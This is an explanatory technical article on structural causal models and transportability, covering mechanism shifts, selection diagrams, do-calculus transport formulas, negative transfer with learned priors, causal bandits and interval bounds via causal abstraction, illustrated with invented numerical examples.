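# Using structural causal models to decide when knowledge transfers between tasks whose mechanisms differ

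## Tasks as sets of mechanisms

A structural causal model (SCM) describes a system with a set of equations, one per variable. Each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Economists used such models in the 1940s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later generalized them to cases where the exact functions are unknown. Researchers mostly use them to work out what an intervention would do, but also to think about transfer, which means using something learned in one setting (the effect of a drug, the weights of a classifier) in another.

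Transfer works better between similar settings, but "similar" needs a careful definition. Two hospitals can have very different patients even though a drug acts the same way on all of them. In SCM terms, the hospitals share some equations and differ in others, and which equations they share determines what transfers. A domain is a population or setting that data come from, described by one SCM. A task is a prediction or estimation problem in a domain. Source tasks supply the knowledge that someone wants to use in the target task.

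### Age, treatment and recovery

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, start from a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York City, where people are older on average. Their model has three variables: age, treatment and an outcome, which can be recovery. Older people seek treatment more often than younger people, and age also affects the outcome directly. With one letter for each variable, the equations are:

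```
age:         Z := f_Z(U_Z)
treatment:   X := f_X(Z, U_X)
recovery:    Y := f_Y(X, Z, U_Y)
```

The sign := means that the right side sets the left side and not the reverse, so giving someone the treatment changes their chance of recovery but not their age. Leaving recovery out of the equation for treatment amounts to assuming that doctors do not choose patients by how well they later do. The U terms are noise, assumed to be independent of one another. If U_X and U_Y were dependent, the likely reason would be a confounder, which is a common cause of treatment and recovery, such as income, that is missing from the model. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph, with arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y.

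A mechanism is one variable's equation together with the distribution of its noise. Here is a version with made-up numbers, where each variable is 0 or 1, Z = 1 means "over 65", and each U is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1:

```
Z := 1 if U_Z < 0.4,                    else 0
X := 1 if U_X < 0.3 + 0.4 Z,            else 0
Y := 1 if U_Y < 0.7 + 0.2 X − 0.4 Z,    else 0
```

Forty percent of patients are over 65. Doctors treat 30% of younger patients and 70% of older ones, and treatment raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points in both groups.

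Because the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution splits into one term per mechanism:

```
P(z, x, y) = P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z)
```

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) calls this the causal, or disentangled, factorisation. The rules of probability allow others, such as P(y) · P(x | y) · P(z | x, y), which are equally correct for a single population. But their terms do not correspond to mechanisms, which matters once something changes. Suppose the equations above describe city A. City B has an older population but is otherwise identical. City C has the same age distribution as A, but its doctors give the treatment to far more old people and far fewer young people.

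| | City A | City B | City C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients over 65 | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Younger patients who get the treatment | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Older patients who get the treatment | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| What the treatment adds to recovery, at either age | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Recovery among the treated | 66% | 54% | 56% |
| Recovery among the untreated | 61% | 45% | 67% |

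Only P(z) changes between A and B, but overall recovery falls from 63% to 50%, the share of over-65s among the treated rises from 61% to 90%, and the gap in recovery between treated and untreated patients widens from about 5 points to about 9. All three terms change in the factorisation that starts from P(y). In City C, treated patients recover less often than untreated ones, by more than 11 points, although the treatment helps every group exactly as much as it does in A. A classifier that learned in A to predict higher recovery for treated patients would be relying on a pattern that reverses in C.

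### How tasks come to differ

A mechanism shift is a difference between two tasks in one or more mechanisms. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) writes it as replacing one factor in the factorisation and keeping the rest.

The mildest kind changes only the distribution of the noise, as in City B. Age has no causes in the model, and a variable without causes can shift only in this way (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026, *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*). Such a shift can affect variables far downstream. In an example from *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025), people's activity changes because the users are now younger, but the relation between demographics and activity stays the same, so whatever a model had learned about that relation still holds.

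City C differs from A in a function. For linear equations, *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) distinguishes a change in the intercept from a change in the strength of one arrow, and both from an arbitrary change. If the 0.7 in the recovery equation drops to 0.6, perhaps because general care is worse, the treatment still adds 20 points and the trial's main finding holds. If the 0.2 drops to 0.05, the finding is wrong for City C. Data often cannot distinguish changed noise from a changed function, since many combinations of the two give the same P(y | x, z). For most questions about transfer this doesn't matter, because the calculation needs only the conditional distribution.

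A variable can also have different parents in different tasks. A city that assigns the treatment by lottery has no arrow from age to treatment. A hospital that offers it only to patients who are already getting better has reversed the arrow between treatment and recovery. These cases are harder, and Pearl and Bareinboim mostly assume that the two domains share one graph. They set aside both reversed arrows and graphs where the source has arrows that the target lacks. Felekis and colleagues also assume a shared graph. One can keep the age arrow in the lottery city by treating the lottery as a function that ignores age. This is safe, but it discards the useful fact that age and treatment are independent there.

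### Two assumptions about change

The definition of an SCM does not guarantee that real-world changes will affect only one equation at a time. The case for expecting this rests on examples like one from Schölkopf and colleagues about weather stations. Altitude affects temperature through nearly the same physics in Austria and Switzerland, but the two countries have different distributions of altitude, so their joint distributions of altitude and temperature differ. If we instead split the joint distribution into the distribution of temperature and the distribution of altitude given temperature, both parts would probably differ between the countries.

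They generalise this into the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which says that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged and that knowing some mechanisms gives no information about the rest. The first claim can hold when the second fails. For example, if cities that treat more patients also tend to have better aftercare, a city's treatment equation is evidence about its recovery equation, even if changing the doctors' habits would not affect the aftercare. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) relies on the second claim and explicitly assumes that, across environments, the parameters of the treatment mechanism are drawn independently of those of the outcome mechanism.

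The claim about influence can fail too. Beretta gives the example of a virus and a vaccine. Vaccination intervenes on the presence of the virus, but the virus adapts, which changes a mechanism that nobody targeted. An antibiotic would have much the same effect in the three-variable model. A city that prescribes more of it breeds more resistance, so a shift in the treatment equation causes a shift in the recovery equation. Beretta also notes a limit on what an SCM can express. When a competition admits the ten best entrants, one person's result depends on everyone else's score, so an equation that takes only that person's own values cannot capture it. Similarly, whether a hospital with ten beds can admit a patient depends on the other patients.

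The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few terms in the causal factorisation. Schölkopf and colleagues present it as a consequence of independent mechanisms, but it is a separate assumption about how the world tends to change, because mechanisms that vary independently can all vary at once.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "sparse". In *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024), it means that at least one mechanism stays fixed, so nineteen changes out of twenty would qualify. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) requires each variable's mechanism to differ between two contexts with probability below one half, which still permits nearly ten changes out of twenty on average. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026)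 uses the softest version, a prior that favours small shift probabilities but can be outweighed by data.

The usual reason for believing in sparsity is that interventions are narrow. Laboratory interventions in biology tend to target one feature at a time, and *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) argues that agents can rarely influence many variables at once, though it concedes that the assumption is hard to verify directly. The argument seems to fit experiments better than pairs of cities. Los Angeles and New York differ in age, income, climate and hospital funding all at once, and no single intervention produced the difference.

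If the assumption holds, a model with the correct causal direction can have far fewer parameters to re-estimate when the task changes. Bengio and colleagues count these parameters for two variables with N possible values each, where the first causes the second and only the distribution of the cause changes. The model with the correct direction has N − 1 parameters to re-estimate, and the model with the reversed direction has N² − 1. With ten values, the counts are 9 and 99. But the count alone does not determine how fast each model adapts. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) found in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* that the reversed model sometimes adapts faster when the change is made to the effect instead of the cause.

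### Marking what may have changed

The changed set is the set of variables whose mechanisms may differ between two tasks. From city A to city B it contains only age, and from A to C only treatment. A selection diagram is the causal graph with an extra marker, usually drawn as a square, pointing at every variable in the changed set:

```
A to B:   □ → Z     Z → X     Z → Y     X → Y
A to C:   □ → X     Z → X     Z → Y     X → Y
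```

Pearl and Bareinboim add a marker wherever the function or the noise distribution might differ. Omitting a marker is the stronger assumption, because it asserts that the mechanism is the same in both domains. An unnecessary marker only weakens the conclusions somewhat. In the diagram for A and B, recovery has no marker, which justifies reweighting the age-specific effects from A by the age distribution in B. If every variable had a marker, no mechanism could be assumed to be shared, and the source experiment would not help. The diagram shows which mechanisms may differ but not by how much, which is a limitation when an exact answer is unavailable and a range would be enough.

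A difference in the data does not determine where the markers go, so someone has to decide. Pearl and Bareinboim show this with a version of their example in which the study recorded language proficiency instead of age. If proficiency differs between the two cities, the same data fit two explanations. New Yorkers may be older, in which case the treatment effect may need correcting, or the ages may be the same and New Yorkers may learn the language younger, in which case the Los Angeles result applies unchanged.

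*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar problem in testing deployed models, where a feature can change because the underlying behaviour changed or because the process that records it did. The experiment compared two correction methods, one for each of these mechanisms. Each method was accurate only when its own mechanism had changed and the other had not.

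### Priors learned from other tasks

So far, the knowledge transferred has been a fact about a population. In machine learning, it is more often a starting point for further learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the model's parameters, and updates it as data arrive. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty in Bayesian Meta-learning* (2021) contrasts the ordinary approach, in which a person chooses the prior from knowledge of the problem, with meta-learning, in which an algorithm infers a learned prior from data on several related tasks.

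*Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski, 2026) gives the standard form. The parameters φ of each task follow a normal distribution with centre θ, which all tasks share, and variance σ², which controls how far a task can stray from the centre. On a new task, the learner looks for parameters that fit the new data without going too far from θ. Methods formulated without priors can also behave this way. According to *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018), MAML, a popular meta-learning algorithm that learns a good starting point for gradient descent, acts roughly like an algorithm that learns the mean of a normal prior.

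An example with one parameter shows what this buys. Let φ be the number of days by which a treatment shortens an illness. Across several source diseases the effect has been about 6 days, give or take 1, so the learned prior is a normal distribution with centre 6 and standard deviation 1. On a new disease, each matched pair of patients gives one noisy reading of φ with a standard deviation of 4 days. The prior then weighs as much as 4²/1² = 16 readings, and after n readings the estimate is:

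```
estimate = (16 × 6 + n × average reading) / (16 + n)
```

Compare this with simply averaging the readings, for two target diseases. In one the treatment saves 6.5 days. In the other it does nothing.

| | True effect 6.5 days | True effect 0 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared error after 4 readings, no prior | 4 | 4 |
| Mean squared error after 4 readings, learned prior | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Readings until the typical error is 1 day, no prior | 16 | 16 |
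| Readings until the typical error is 1 day, learned prior | 0 | 87 |

Before any patient enrols, the prior is already accurate to within half a day for the disease that resembles the sources. For the other disease, the learner needs more than five times as much data as it would with no prior.

Symptoms are a poor guide to which kind of target a learner faces. Mäkinen and colleagues mention diabetes, where type 1 and type 2 have overlapping symptoms although type 1 comes from impaired insulin production and type 2 from impaired response to insulin. A learner that pooled source tasks by patients' symptoms could easily centre its prior on the wrong mechanism. A single shared θ makes this worse, since it gives every target the same starting point and provides no way to tell which source tasks are relevant.

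### Negative transfer

The right-hand column of that table is a case of negative transfer: knowledge from the source makes performance on the target worse. The problem is common enough that Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, reviewed about fifty approaches to avoiding it. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, made the idea exact. Write R for the risk on the target, meaning the average loss on new target cases, A for a learning algorithm, S for the source data and T for the target data. The negative transfer gap is:

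```
R( A(S, T) ) − R( A(∅, T) )
```

Negative transfer occurs when the gap is positive. With squared error as the loss and four readings, the gap is 0.32 − 4 = −3.68 for the disease that resembles the sources and 23.2 − 4 = +19.2 for the other. Wang and colleagues require the same algorithm in both terms, since otherwise the difference might come from the choice of algorithm rather than the source data. Mäkinen and colleagues also use a difference in risk, comparing against a predictor trained only on the target.

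Whether the learned prior helps depends on the amount of target data. In the example, it helps as long as the squared distance between the true effect and the prior's centre is less than 2σ² + 16/n. If the treatment saves 3 days for a particular disease, the distance is 3, and the prior helps with one or two readings but hurts from the third onward. Wang and colleagues make the more general point that with plenty of labelled target data, even a slightly different source can hurt.

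At the other extreme is zero-shot use, where a model is applied to a target with no target data (few-shot use allows a small sample). The learner without a source is then close to guessing. Almost any model beats it, so a model can be badly wrong in a new region and still not count as a case of negative transfer. For zero-shot problems, the gap is therefore a weak test, and the size of the error is more informative.

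Wang and colleagues trace negative transfer to divergence between the joint distributions of source and target. That measure alone is too coarse. Cities A and B have quite different joint distributions, yet the age-specific effects carry over perfectly. Conversely, in a city that treats few people, changing only the 0.2 in the recovery equation might barely move the joint distribution, but it would invalidate the one number the trial was meant to estimate.

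For any source and target task, an analyst has to work out which mechanisms the two share, what evidence supports this, and what follows for the target. The result may be a number, a range of numbers, or a decision to start again from target data.

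## Carrying a treatment effect from one population to another

A trial measures what happens when researchers assign a treatment. In an SCM, assigning a treatment means replacing the treatment equation with a constant. Pearl writes this as do(x), so P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of outcomes if everyone received treatment x, while P(y | x) is the distribution among people who happened to receive it. The two can differ widely. In city C, 56% of treated patients recover, but 74% would recover if doctors treated everybody.

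The Los Angeles trial gives P(y | do(x)), both overall and within groups of patients. New York has no trial, only records of who got the treatment and how they fared. The aim is to calculate P*(y | do(x)), where the asterisk marks quantities for New York, from the trial and the New York records. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the right calculation depends on why the cities differ.

### The cities differ in age

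Suppose the only marker in the selection diagram points at age, and the trial has measured the effect separately in each age group. In the earlier made-up model the treatment added 20 points at every age, so an older city would have had a lower recovery rate but the same treatment effect. Here are new invented numbers in which the treatment works better for younger people:

| | Younger | Older |
| --- | --- | --- |
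| Recovery without treatment, Los Angeles trial | 60% | 40% |
| Recovery with treatment, Los Angeles trial | 90% | 50% |
| Share of Los Angeles | 60% | 40% |
| Share of New York | 20% | 80% |

The average benefit in Los Angeles is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 points. For New York we keep the age-specific results and swap in New York's ages, which gives 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points. Pearl and Bareinboim call the general version a transport formula:

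```
P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)
```

Demographers have reweighted in this way for about a century. As with cities A and B, the reweighting is valid only because recovery has no marker. The formula also needs little data from New York, and a census would supply it.

### The cities differ in a proxy for age

In the earlier version of the example, the studies recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency has no effect on treatment or recovery, but it correlates with both because older people tend to be more proficient. Suppose that in Los Angeles every older person is proficient and no younger person is. The trial then reports a benefit of 10 points for proficient patients and 30 points for the rest. Proficient people make up 40% of Los Angeles and 80% of New York. Every number in the transport formula is the same as before, so the formula again gives 14 points.

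But suppose the two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers simply learn the language younger, so that two thirds of the younger ones are already proficient. The response to treatment depends on age and not on language, so the true benefit in New York is 22 points, exactly as in Los Angeles. The correct formula makes no adjustment:

```
P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))
```

Reweighting fails because proficient people differ in age between the two cities. In Los Angeles they are all older, while in New York half of them are younger, so their average benefit in New York is 20 points rather than 10.

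Pearl and Bareinboim show that we cannot determine which formula to use from one city's records alone. Comparing the two cities' records helps somewhat. If the cities differ only in language learning, treatment and recovery should have the same joint distribution in both, whereas their rates would usually differ if one city's population were older. A match would support carrying the effect over unchanged, though it could also occur because two differences cancel out.

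### The cities differ in how patients respond

In the last version, the variable that differs lies between treatment and outcome. Say a drug protects against heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol and partly in other ways, and the marker points at cholesterol because New Yorkers' cholesterol responds less to the drug. Again with invented numbers:

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
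| Normal cholesterol, Los Angeles | 30% | 80% |
| Normal cholesterol, New York | 30% | 50% |
| Stay healthy if cholesterol is normal | 70% | 80% |
| Stay healthy if cholesterol is raised | 40% | 50% |

In Los Angeles 74% of people on the drug stay healthy, against 49% of those without it, a benefit of 25 points. In New York the figures are 65% and 49%, so the benefit is 16 points. This calculation weights each arm by the cholesterol levels that people in that arm reach in New York:

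```
P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z | x)
```

The age formula would be wrong here. If half of New Yorkers take the drug, 40% of the whole city has normal cholesterol, and weighting both arms by that figure gives a benefit of 10 points. This calculation compares people with the same cholesterol, so it leaves out any benefit that comes from lowering cholesterol.

The formula uses ordinary New York records to estimate the drug's effect on cholesterol. This works only if no hidden factor affects both whether people take the drug and their cholesterol. If health-conscious people are more likely to take the drug and also eat better, the estimate will overstate the effect. Investigators can then run a second randomised experiment in New York that measures only cholesterol, which costs more than consulting records but much less than following participants until heart disease develops.

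Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, find the same structure in development programmes. Pilots often employ unusually well-qualified staff, so how carefully staff deliver the programme changes when a government scales it up. That care is an intermediate variable between the programme and its results.

### A definition and a test

A treatment effect is transportable if any two models that fit the selection diagram and generate the same available data also give the same effect in the target population. The available data are observational and experimental data from the source population and observational data from the target.

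The test for this relies on d-separation, a way to read independence off a graph. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path where two arrowheads do not meet. It also blocks the path if two arrowheads do meet at some variable on the path (→ V ←) and the set contains neither V nor anything downstream of V. Two coin tosses show why this second, less obvious rule holds. The tosses are independent, but once you know that at least one came up tails, learning that the first was heads tells you the second was tails.

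The test uses the causal diagram with every arrow into the treatment deleted, since randomisation removes those influences. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables S-admissible if, together with the treatment, it blocks every path from the markers to the outcome in this diagram. If the set contains only variables that precede treatment, reweighting the source results by the distribution of those variables in the target gives the treatment effect in the target.

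When the populations differ in age, adjusting for age blocks the path □ → age → recovery. When they differ in language proficiency, the path is □ → proficiency ← age → recovery. The arrowheads meet at proficiency, so the path is already blocked, and adjusting for proficiency opens it and creates the error. In city C, the only marker points at treatment, so deleting the arrows into treatment disconnects the marker. A trial in city A therefore applies to C without correction, even though the two cities' records look very different.

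Hünermund and Bareinboim apply the test to two cities in western India, Vadodara and Mumbai. Banerjee and colleagues ran a randomised trial there that gave schools an extra teacher for children who had fallen behind. The gains in maths were similar, but the gains in language were smaller in Mumbai, where families were wealthier and children already read better. If the cities differ only in family income, reweighting Vadodara's results by Mumbai's incomes predicts Mumbai's effect. But no transport formula exists if income and achievement share even one hidden cause, such as parents' education. Adjusting for income then opens the path □ → income ← hidden cause → achievement, and not adjusting leaves □ → income → achievement open.

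The diagram may also omit a difference between the schools. Banerjee and colleagues noted that Mumbai's were better equipped. If equipment changes how much an extra teacher helps, and nobody measured the equipment, then achievement needs its own marker, and reweighting by income is wrong for that reason too.

### The rules behind the formulas

The transport formulas follow from do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain do(). Each one applies only if Y and Z are separated, given X and W, in a graph with certain arrows deleted:

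```
Rule 1: drop an observation
  P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)
  delete arrows into X

Rule 2: replace an action with an observation
  P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)
  delete arrows into X and out of Z

Rule 3: drop an action
  P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)
  delete arrows into X and into Z
  (but keep those into any part of Z that is upstream of W)
```

To use the rules across two cities, treat the markers as variables and write s* for the setting that selects New York. The age formula then takes a few lines:

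```
P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)
  = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) · P(z | do(x), s*)   split by age
  = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | do(x), s*)       rule 1
  = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | s*)              rule 3
  = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)
```

In the age example, rule 1 applies because age separates the marker from recovery, and rule 3 applies because treating people does not change their age. The drug does change cholesterol, so rule 3 does not apply in that example. Rule 2 instead turns P(z | do(x), s*) into P*(z | x). For language, one use of rule 1 removes s* from the first line and completes the derivation.

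The aim is to write the effect as an expression in which no term contains both do() and s*. Terms without s* come from the source experiment, and terms without do() come from the target's records. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that finds such an expression whenever one exists. The procedure splits the problem into groups of variables that share hidden causes. For each group, it tries to compute its part of the answer from the target's records or carry it over from the source. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that the procedure is complete, so if it fails, no other method can succeed without further assumptions. When it fails, it also returns the part of the graph that caused the failure.

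For larger diagrams the formula is hard to guess. One of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples has seven variables, and the answer is:

```
P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · Σ_w P*(z | w) · Σ_t P(w | do(x), t) · P*(t)
```

Two of the seven variables do not appear, so nobody needs to measure them. An investigator can learn this before collecting any data, which may be the theory's most practical use.

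### A case with no formula

The smallest diagram without a transport formula has a treatment and an outcome, with a hidden common cause of both and a marker on the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that no formula exists by building two models that fit all the same data. In both models, half the people have a hidden type, and outside a trial exactly those people take the treatment. In Los Angeles, under both models, a person recovers only if they have the type and go untreated, or lack it and get treated.

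The two models differ only in New York. In one, the rule is reversed, so people recover when treatment and type match. In the other, everybody recovers whatever treatment they get.

| Share who recover | Reversed rule | Everybody recovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles records | 0% | 0% |
| Los Angeles trial, either arm | 50% | 50% |
| New York records | 100% | 100% |
| New York, if everyone took the treatment | 50% | 100% |

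More data from Los Angeles cannot help, because the two models have identical equations there and so predict the same result for any experiment of any size. More records from New York cannot help either, since no one there takes the treatment against their type. New York's records alone would give the effect if there were no hidden common cause, and the Los Angeles result would carry over unchanged if there were no marker on recovery.

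What can help is a trial in New York, an extra assumption about how far the recovery mechanism may have moved (which may give an interval for the effect), or a different source. Hünermund and Bareinboim give an example in which two sources succeed together although each fails alone. A treatment acts on an outcome through an intermediate variable, with hidden confounding between treatment and intermediate. Source a differs from the target in how the outcome responds, and source b differs in how the intermediate responds. The target effect combines the part that each source shares with it:

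```
P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_b(y | do(x), do(z)) · P_a(z | do(x))
```

Ordinary meta-analysis would average the two studies' overall effects, neither of which is right for the target population. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) describes this as averaging results from dissimilar populations to draw conclusions about another that differs from them all.

### Transfer for an agent that learns by trial and error

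The same theory applies to an agent that must make repeated decisions in the target. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions and sees only the reward for the one it chose. Its regret is the reward it has lost compared with always choosing the best action. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information about the situation before it chooses, and in a latent contextual bandit it sees only a proxy for the information that matters. *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability* (Deng, Kyrki and Baumann, 2025) gives the example of a car that must choose a driving policy to suit the weather but has only camera images to judge the weather from.

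Their agent starts with a dataset from a source domain that records the context z, the proxy w, the action x and the reward y. In the target it never sees z. They assume that the distribution of contexts differs between the domains, while the mechanisms that produce the proxy and the reward stay the same. This is the other explanation of the language data, in which New Yorkers really are older but only their proficiency is on record. An agent that learned in the source which action pays best for each proxy value will go wrong, because the same proxy value now points to different contexts. The transport formula replaces that part:

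```
p*(y | w, do(x)) = Σ_z p(y | z, x) · p*(z | w)
```

The last term is a problem, since z is hidden in the target. If context and proxy both take only two values, the agent can recover it from how often the proxy equals 1. Write q for that frequency in the target, and q₁ and q₀ for the frequency in the source when z = 1 and when z = 0. The share of target cases with z = 1, from which Bayes' rule gives p*(z | w), is then:

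```
p*(z=1) = (q − q₀) / (q₁ − q₀)
```

In one of their simulated settings, the proxy equals 1 in 80% of cases when the context z is 1 and in 10% when z is 0. The context is 1 in 90% of source cases and 10% of target cases, and the agent earns a reward when its action is the opposite of the context. The proxy equals 1 in 17% of target cases, so the formula gives (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.10, the correct share of target cases with z = 1. The best source policy is always to choose action 0, which earns the reward in 90% of source cases but only 10% of target cases.

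Deng and colleagues ran 100 simulations with 1,000 source samples each. Agents that copied the source's proxy-to-reward relation did much worse than agents that started with nothing, which is negative transfer. The agent that used the transport formula avoided this, but it did not do significantly better than a standard learner with no source data, probably because the two-valued problem is so easy to learn from scratch.

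For complex proxies, they used an autoencoder, a neural network with an encoder that estimates the context from the proxy and a decoder that reconstructs the proxy from the context. The decoder represents a mechanism the domains share, so they trained it on source data and reused it in the target. The encoder depends on how common each context is, so the agent relearned it in the target. They tested this on data derived from a child-care study, with 25 measurements per child, and on images of handwritten digits. Over 1,000 steps, averaged over five runs, the causal agent had lower regret than both an agent that also kept the source encoder and an agent with no source data.

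The evidence that the method worked for the intended reason is mixed. On the child-care data, the contexts that the encoder inferred shifted to the target's true distribution. On the images, they moved only slightly towards it in one setting and stayed closer to the source's distribution in the other. Deng and colleagues suspect that a good decoder is not enough to determine the network's internal variables, because those variables have no unique solution. They also rebuilt both datasets to satisfy their assumptions, so the experiments test the method only when the diagram is right.

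Later work extends transportability to bandits and offline reinforcement learning. In *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, Park and Lee (2025) let the agent combine observational and experimental data from several sources. When an effect cannot be calculated exactly from those data, they use a range of possible values to rule out actions. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) applies selection diagrams to agents that learn from a fixed log of past decisions. Both papers and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) assume a known causal graph.

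### What the theory needs and what it leaves out

The most serious limitation of the standard theory is that the analyst must know both the causal graph the populations share and which mechanisms may differ between them. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this requires more knowledge than a causal diagram of a single population does. They argue that the diagram at least makes the assumptions explicit, so others can dispute them. That seems fair, but it doesn't help an analyst who has no idea whether New Yorkers differ in age or in schooling.

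*Transportability without Graphs* (Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou, 2025) offers a partial solution for cases where the causal diagram is unknown. Its method takes a trial from the source and records of the same variables from the target. It searches for a set of patient characteristics such that, among patients who share them, outcomes in the records match outcomes in the trial, for both treated and untreated patients. If the characteristics removed neither the confounding in the records nor the difference between the populations, a match would require the two errors to cancel exactly, which the method assumes does not happen. The method is cautious and returns no answer when it finds no suitable set. In one of the paper's examples, reweighting the trial would be correct, and someone with the diagram would know this, but hidden confounding in the target's records prevents any match.

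Even with the right diagram, the answer is only yes or no. The theory allows any variable to alter the effect of any other, so "no" means that no formula exists without stronger assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim note that more effects become transportable if, for example, some effects add up. A "no" is the same whether New York's hospitals are slightly worse or completely different, because markers do not record the size of a change. A "yes" does not guarantee a precise estimate. If the Los Angeles trial enrolled only a handful of older patients, the age formula is still correct, but most of the New York estimate depends on those few patients.

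A conclusion about whether one effect transfers does not apply to other effects. In the language example, the trial's average effect of 22 points carries over unchanged from Los Angeles to New York. Its 10-point effect among proficient patients does not, and the New York effect for those patients cannot be calculated from the available data. A New York doctor would therefore be wrong to quote the 10-point figure to a proficient patient.

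## Bounding an effect in a region with no data

The yes-or-no theory gives no usable answer in two common situations. Felekis and colleagues illustrate both with a respiratory therapy that a city hospital network has tested and that someone now wants to use in a rural region, where ages and air quality differ. In the first situation, an unmeasured factor such as socioeconomic status affects both who gets the therapy and how well they recover, and do-calculus may then show that no formula for the rural effect exists. In the second, a formula exists but needs rural data that nobody has collected, such as the region's age distribution. Their method, TraCA (transportation via causal abstractions), gives a range for the effect in both situations, but the user has to state how much the rural region may differ from the city.

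### One map for every effect

Causal abstraction is the study of when one causal model faithfully represents another, usually at a different level of detail. For example, physicists can describe a gas by the position and velocity of its particles or by its pressure, temperature and volume (Zennaro, 2025, *Causal Abstraction*). A map from the detailed description to the coarse one is faithful if intervening and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then intervening.

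Felekis and colleagues apply this idea to two models at the same level of detail. The city and the rural region differ only in the mechanisms of a known changed set. A single map K should turn the city's results into the rural ones for every intervention of interest:

```
K applied to P(all variables | do(x))  =  P*(all variables | do(x))    for every x
```

K adjusts each variable in the changed set using only that variable's own value and leaves the other variables unchanged. Where hidden causes link several variables, however, K can adjust them jointly. If such a map exists, that single map transfers every effect.

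Often none exists, even though each effect is transportable on its own. Suppose recovery is the only variable in the changed set and nothing confounds it with treatment, so that rural records would be enough to calculate both rural recovery rates. Here are some made-up rates:

| | City | Rural region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated | 50% | 20% |
| Treated | 60% | 80% |

The map can keep a share a of the city's recovered patients as recovered and turn a share b of the others into recovered patients. Treatment is not one of its inputs, so it has to use the same shares in both arms, and a recovery rate of p becomes b + (a − b)p. Two shares cannot differ by more than 1, so the map can narrow the gap between the arms but cannot widen it. Turning 50% into 20% and 60% into 80% would require a − b = 6.

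Felekis and colleagues call this mismatch between single effects and whole models the compatibility gap. In my made-up case, the gap comes partly from restricting the map, since a map that also used treatment as an input would succeed.

Their exact theory also excludes interventions on only one of two variables when a hidden cause links them and the mechanism of either may change. It therefore does not cover the earlier two-variable case with no transport formula, where a trial sets only the treatment. TraCA's intervals still cover that case because they do not need an exact map.

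### Limiting how far the region may differ

When no exact map exists, TraCA looks for a good approximate one. Felekis and colleagues work this out for linear models with additive noise, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a noise term. With the variables in a vector X, the weights in a matrix W and the noise in a vector U:

```
X = W X + U,   so   X = A U   with   A = (I − W)⁻¹
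```

W contains the direct effects, and A contains the total effects along all paths. An intervention sets to zero the row of W that belongs to the variable it fixes. The method then has five steps:

1. Estimate W and the noise distribution from the city's data, and treat them as correct.
2. List the changed set. Only the weights and noise terms of those variables may differ in the target.
3. Set a limit η on how far each of those weights may move, and a limit ε on how far their noise distribution may move. Any model within both limits is an admissible target.
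4. Find the linear map T that does best against the worst admissible target. The algorithm alternates between improving T and searching for a target on which T does badly.
5. Apply T to the city's results, read off the effect, and add a margin on both sides.

Steps 3 and 4 use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far people's values must move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. Here η and ε limit the size of the change in a marked mechanism. The next case bounds a classifier's worst-case error without such a limit, so a marked mechanism can be anything that fits the diagram and the data.

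The margin adds up the error of the map, the largest effect of moving the weights and the largest effect of moving the noise. The part for the weights relies on a stability bound. If the weights change by ΔW, the total effects change from A to A′, and with d variables:

```
A′ − A = (A ΔW) A + (A ΔW)² A + … + (A ΔW)^(d−1) A
```

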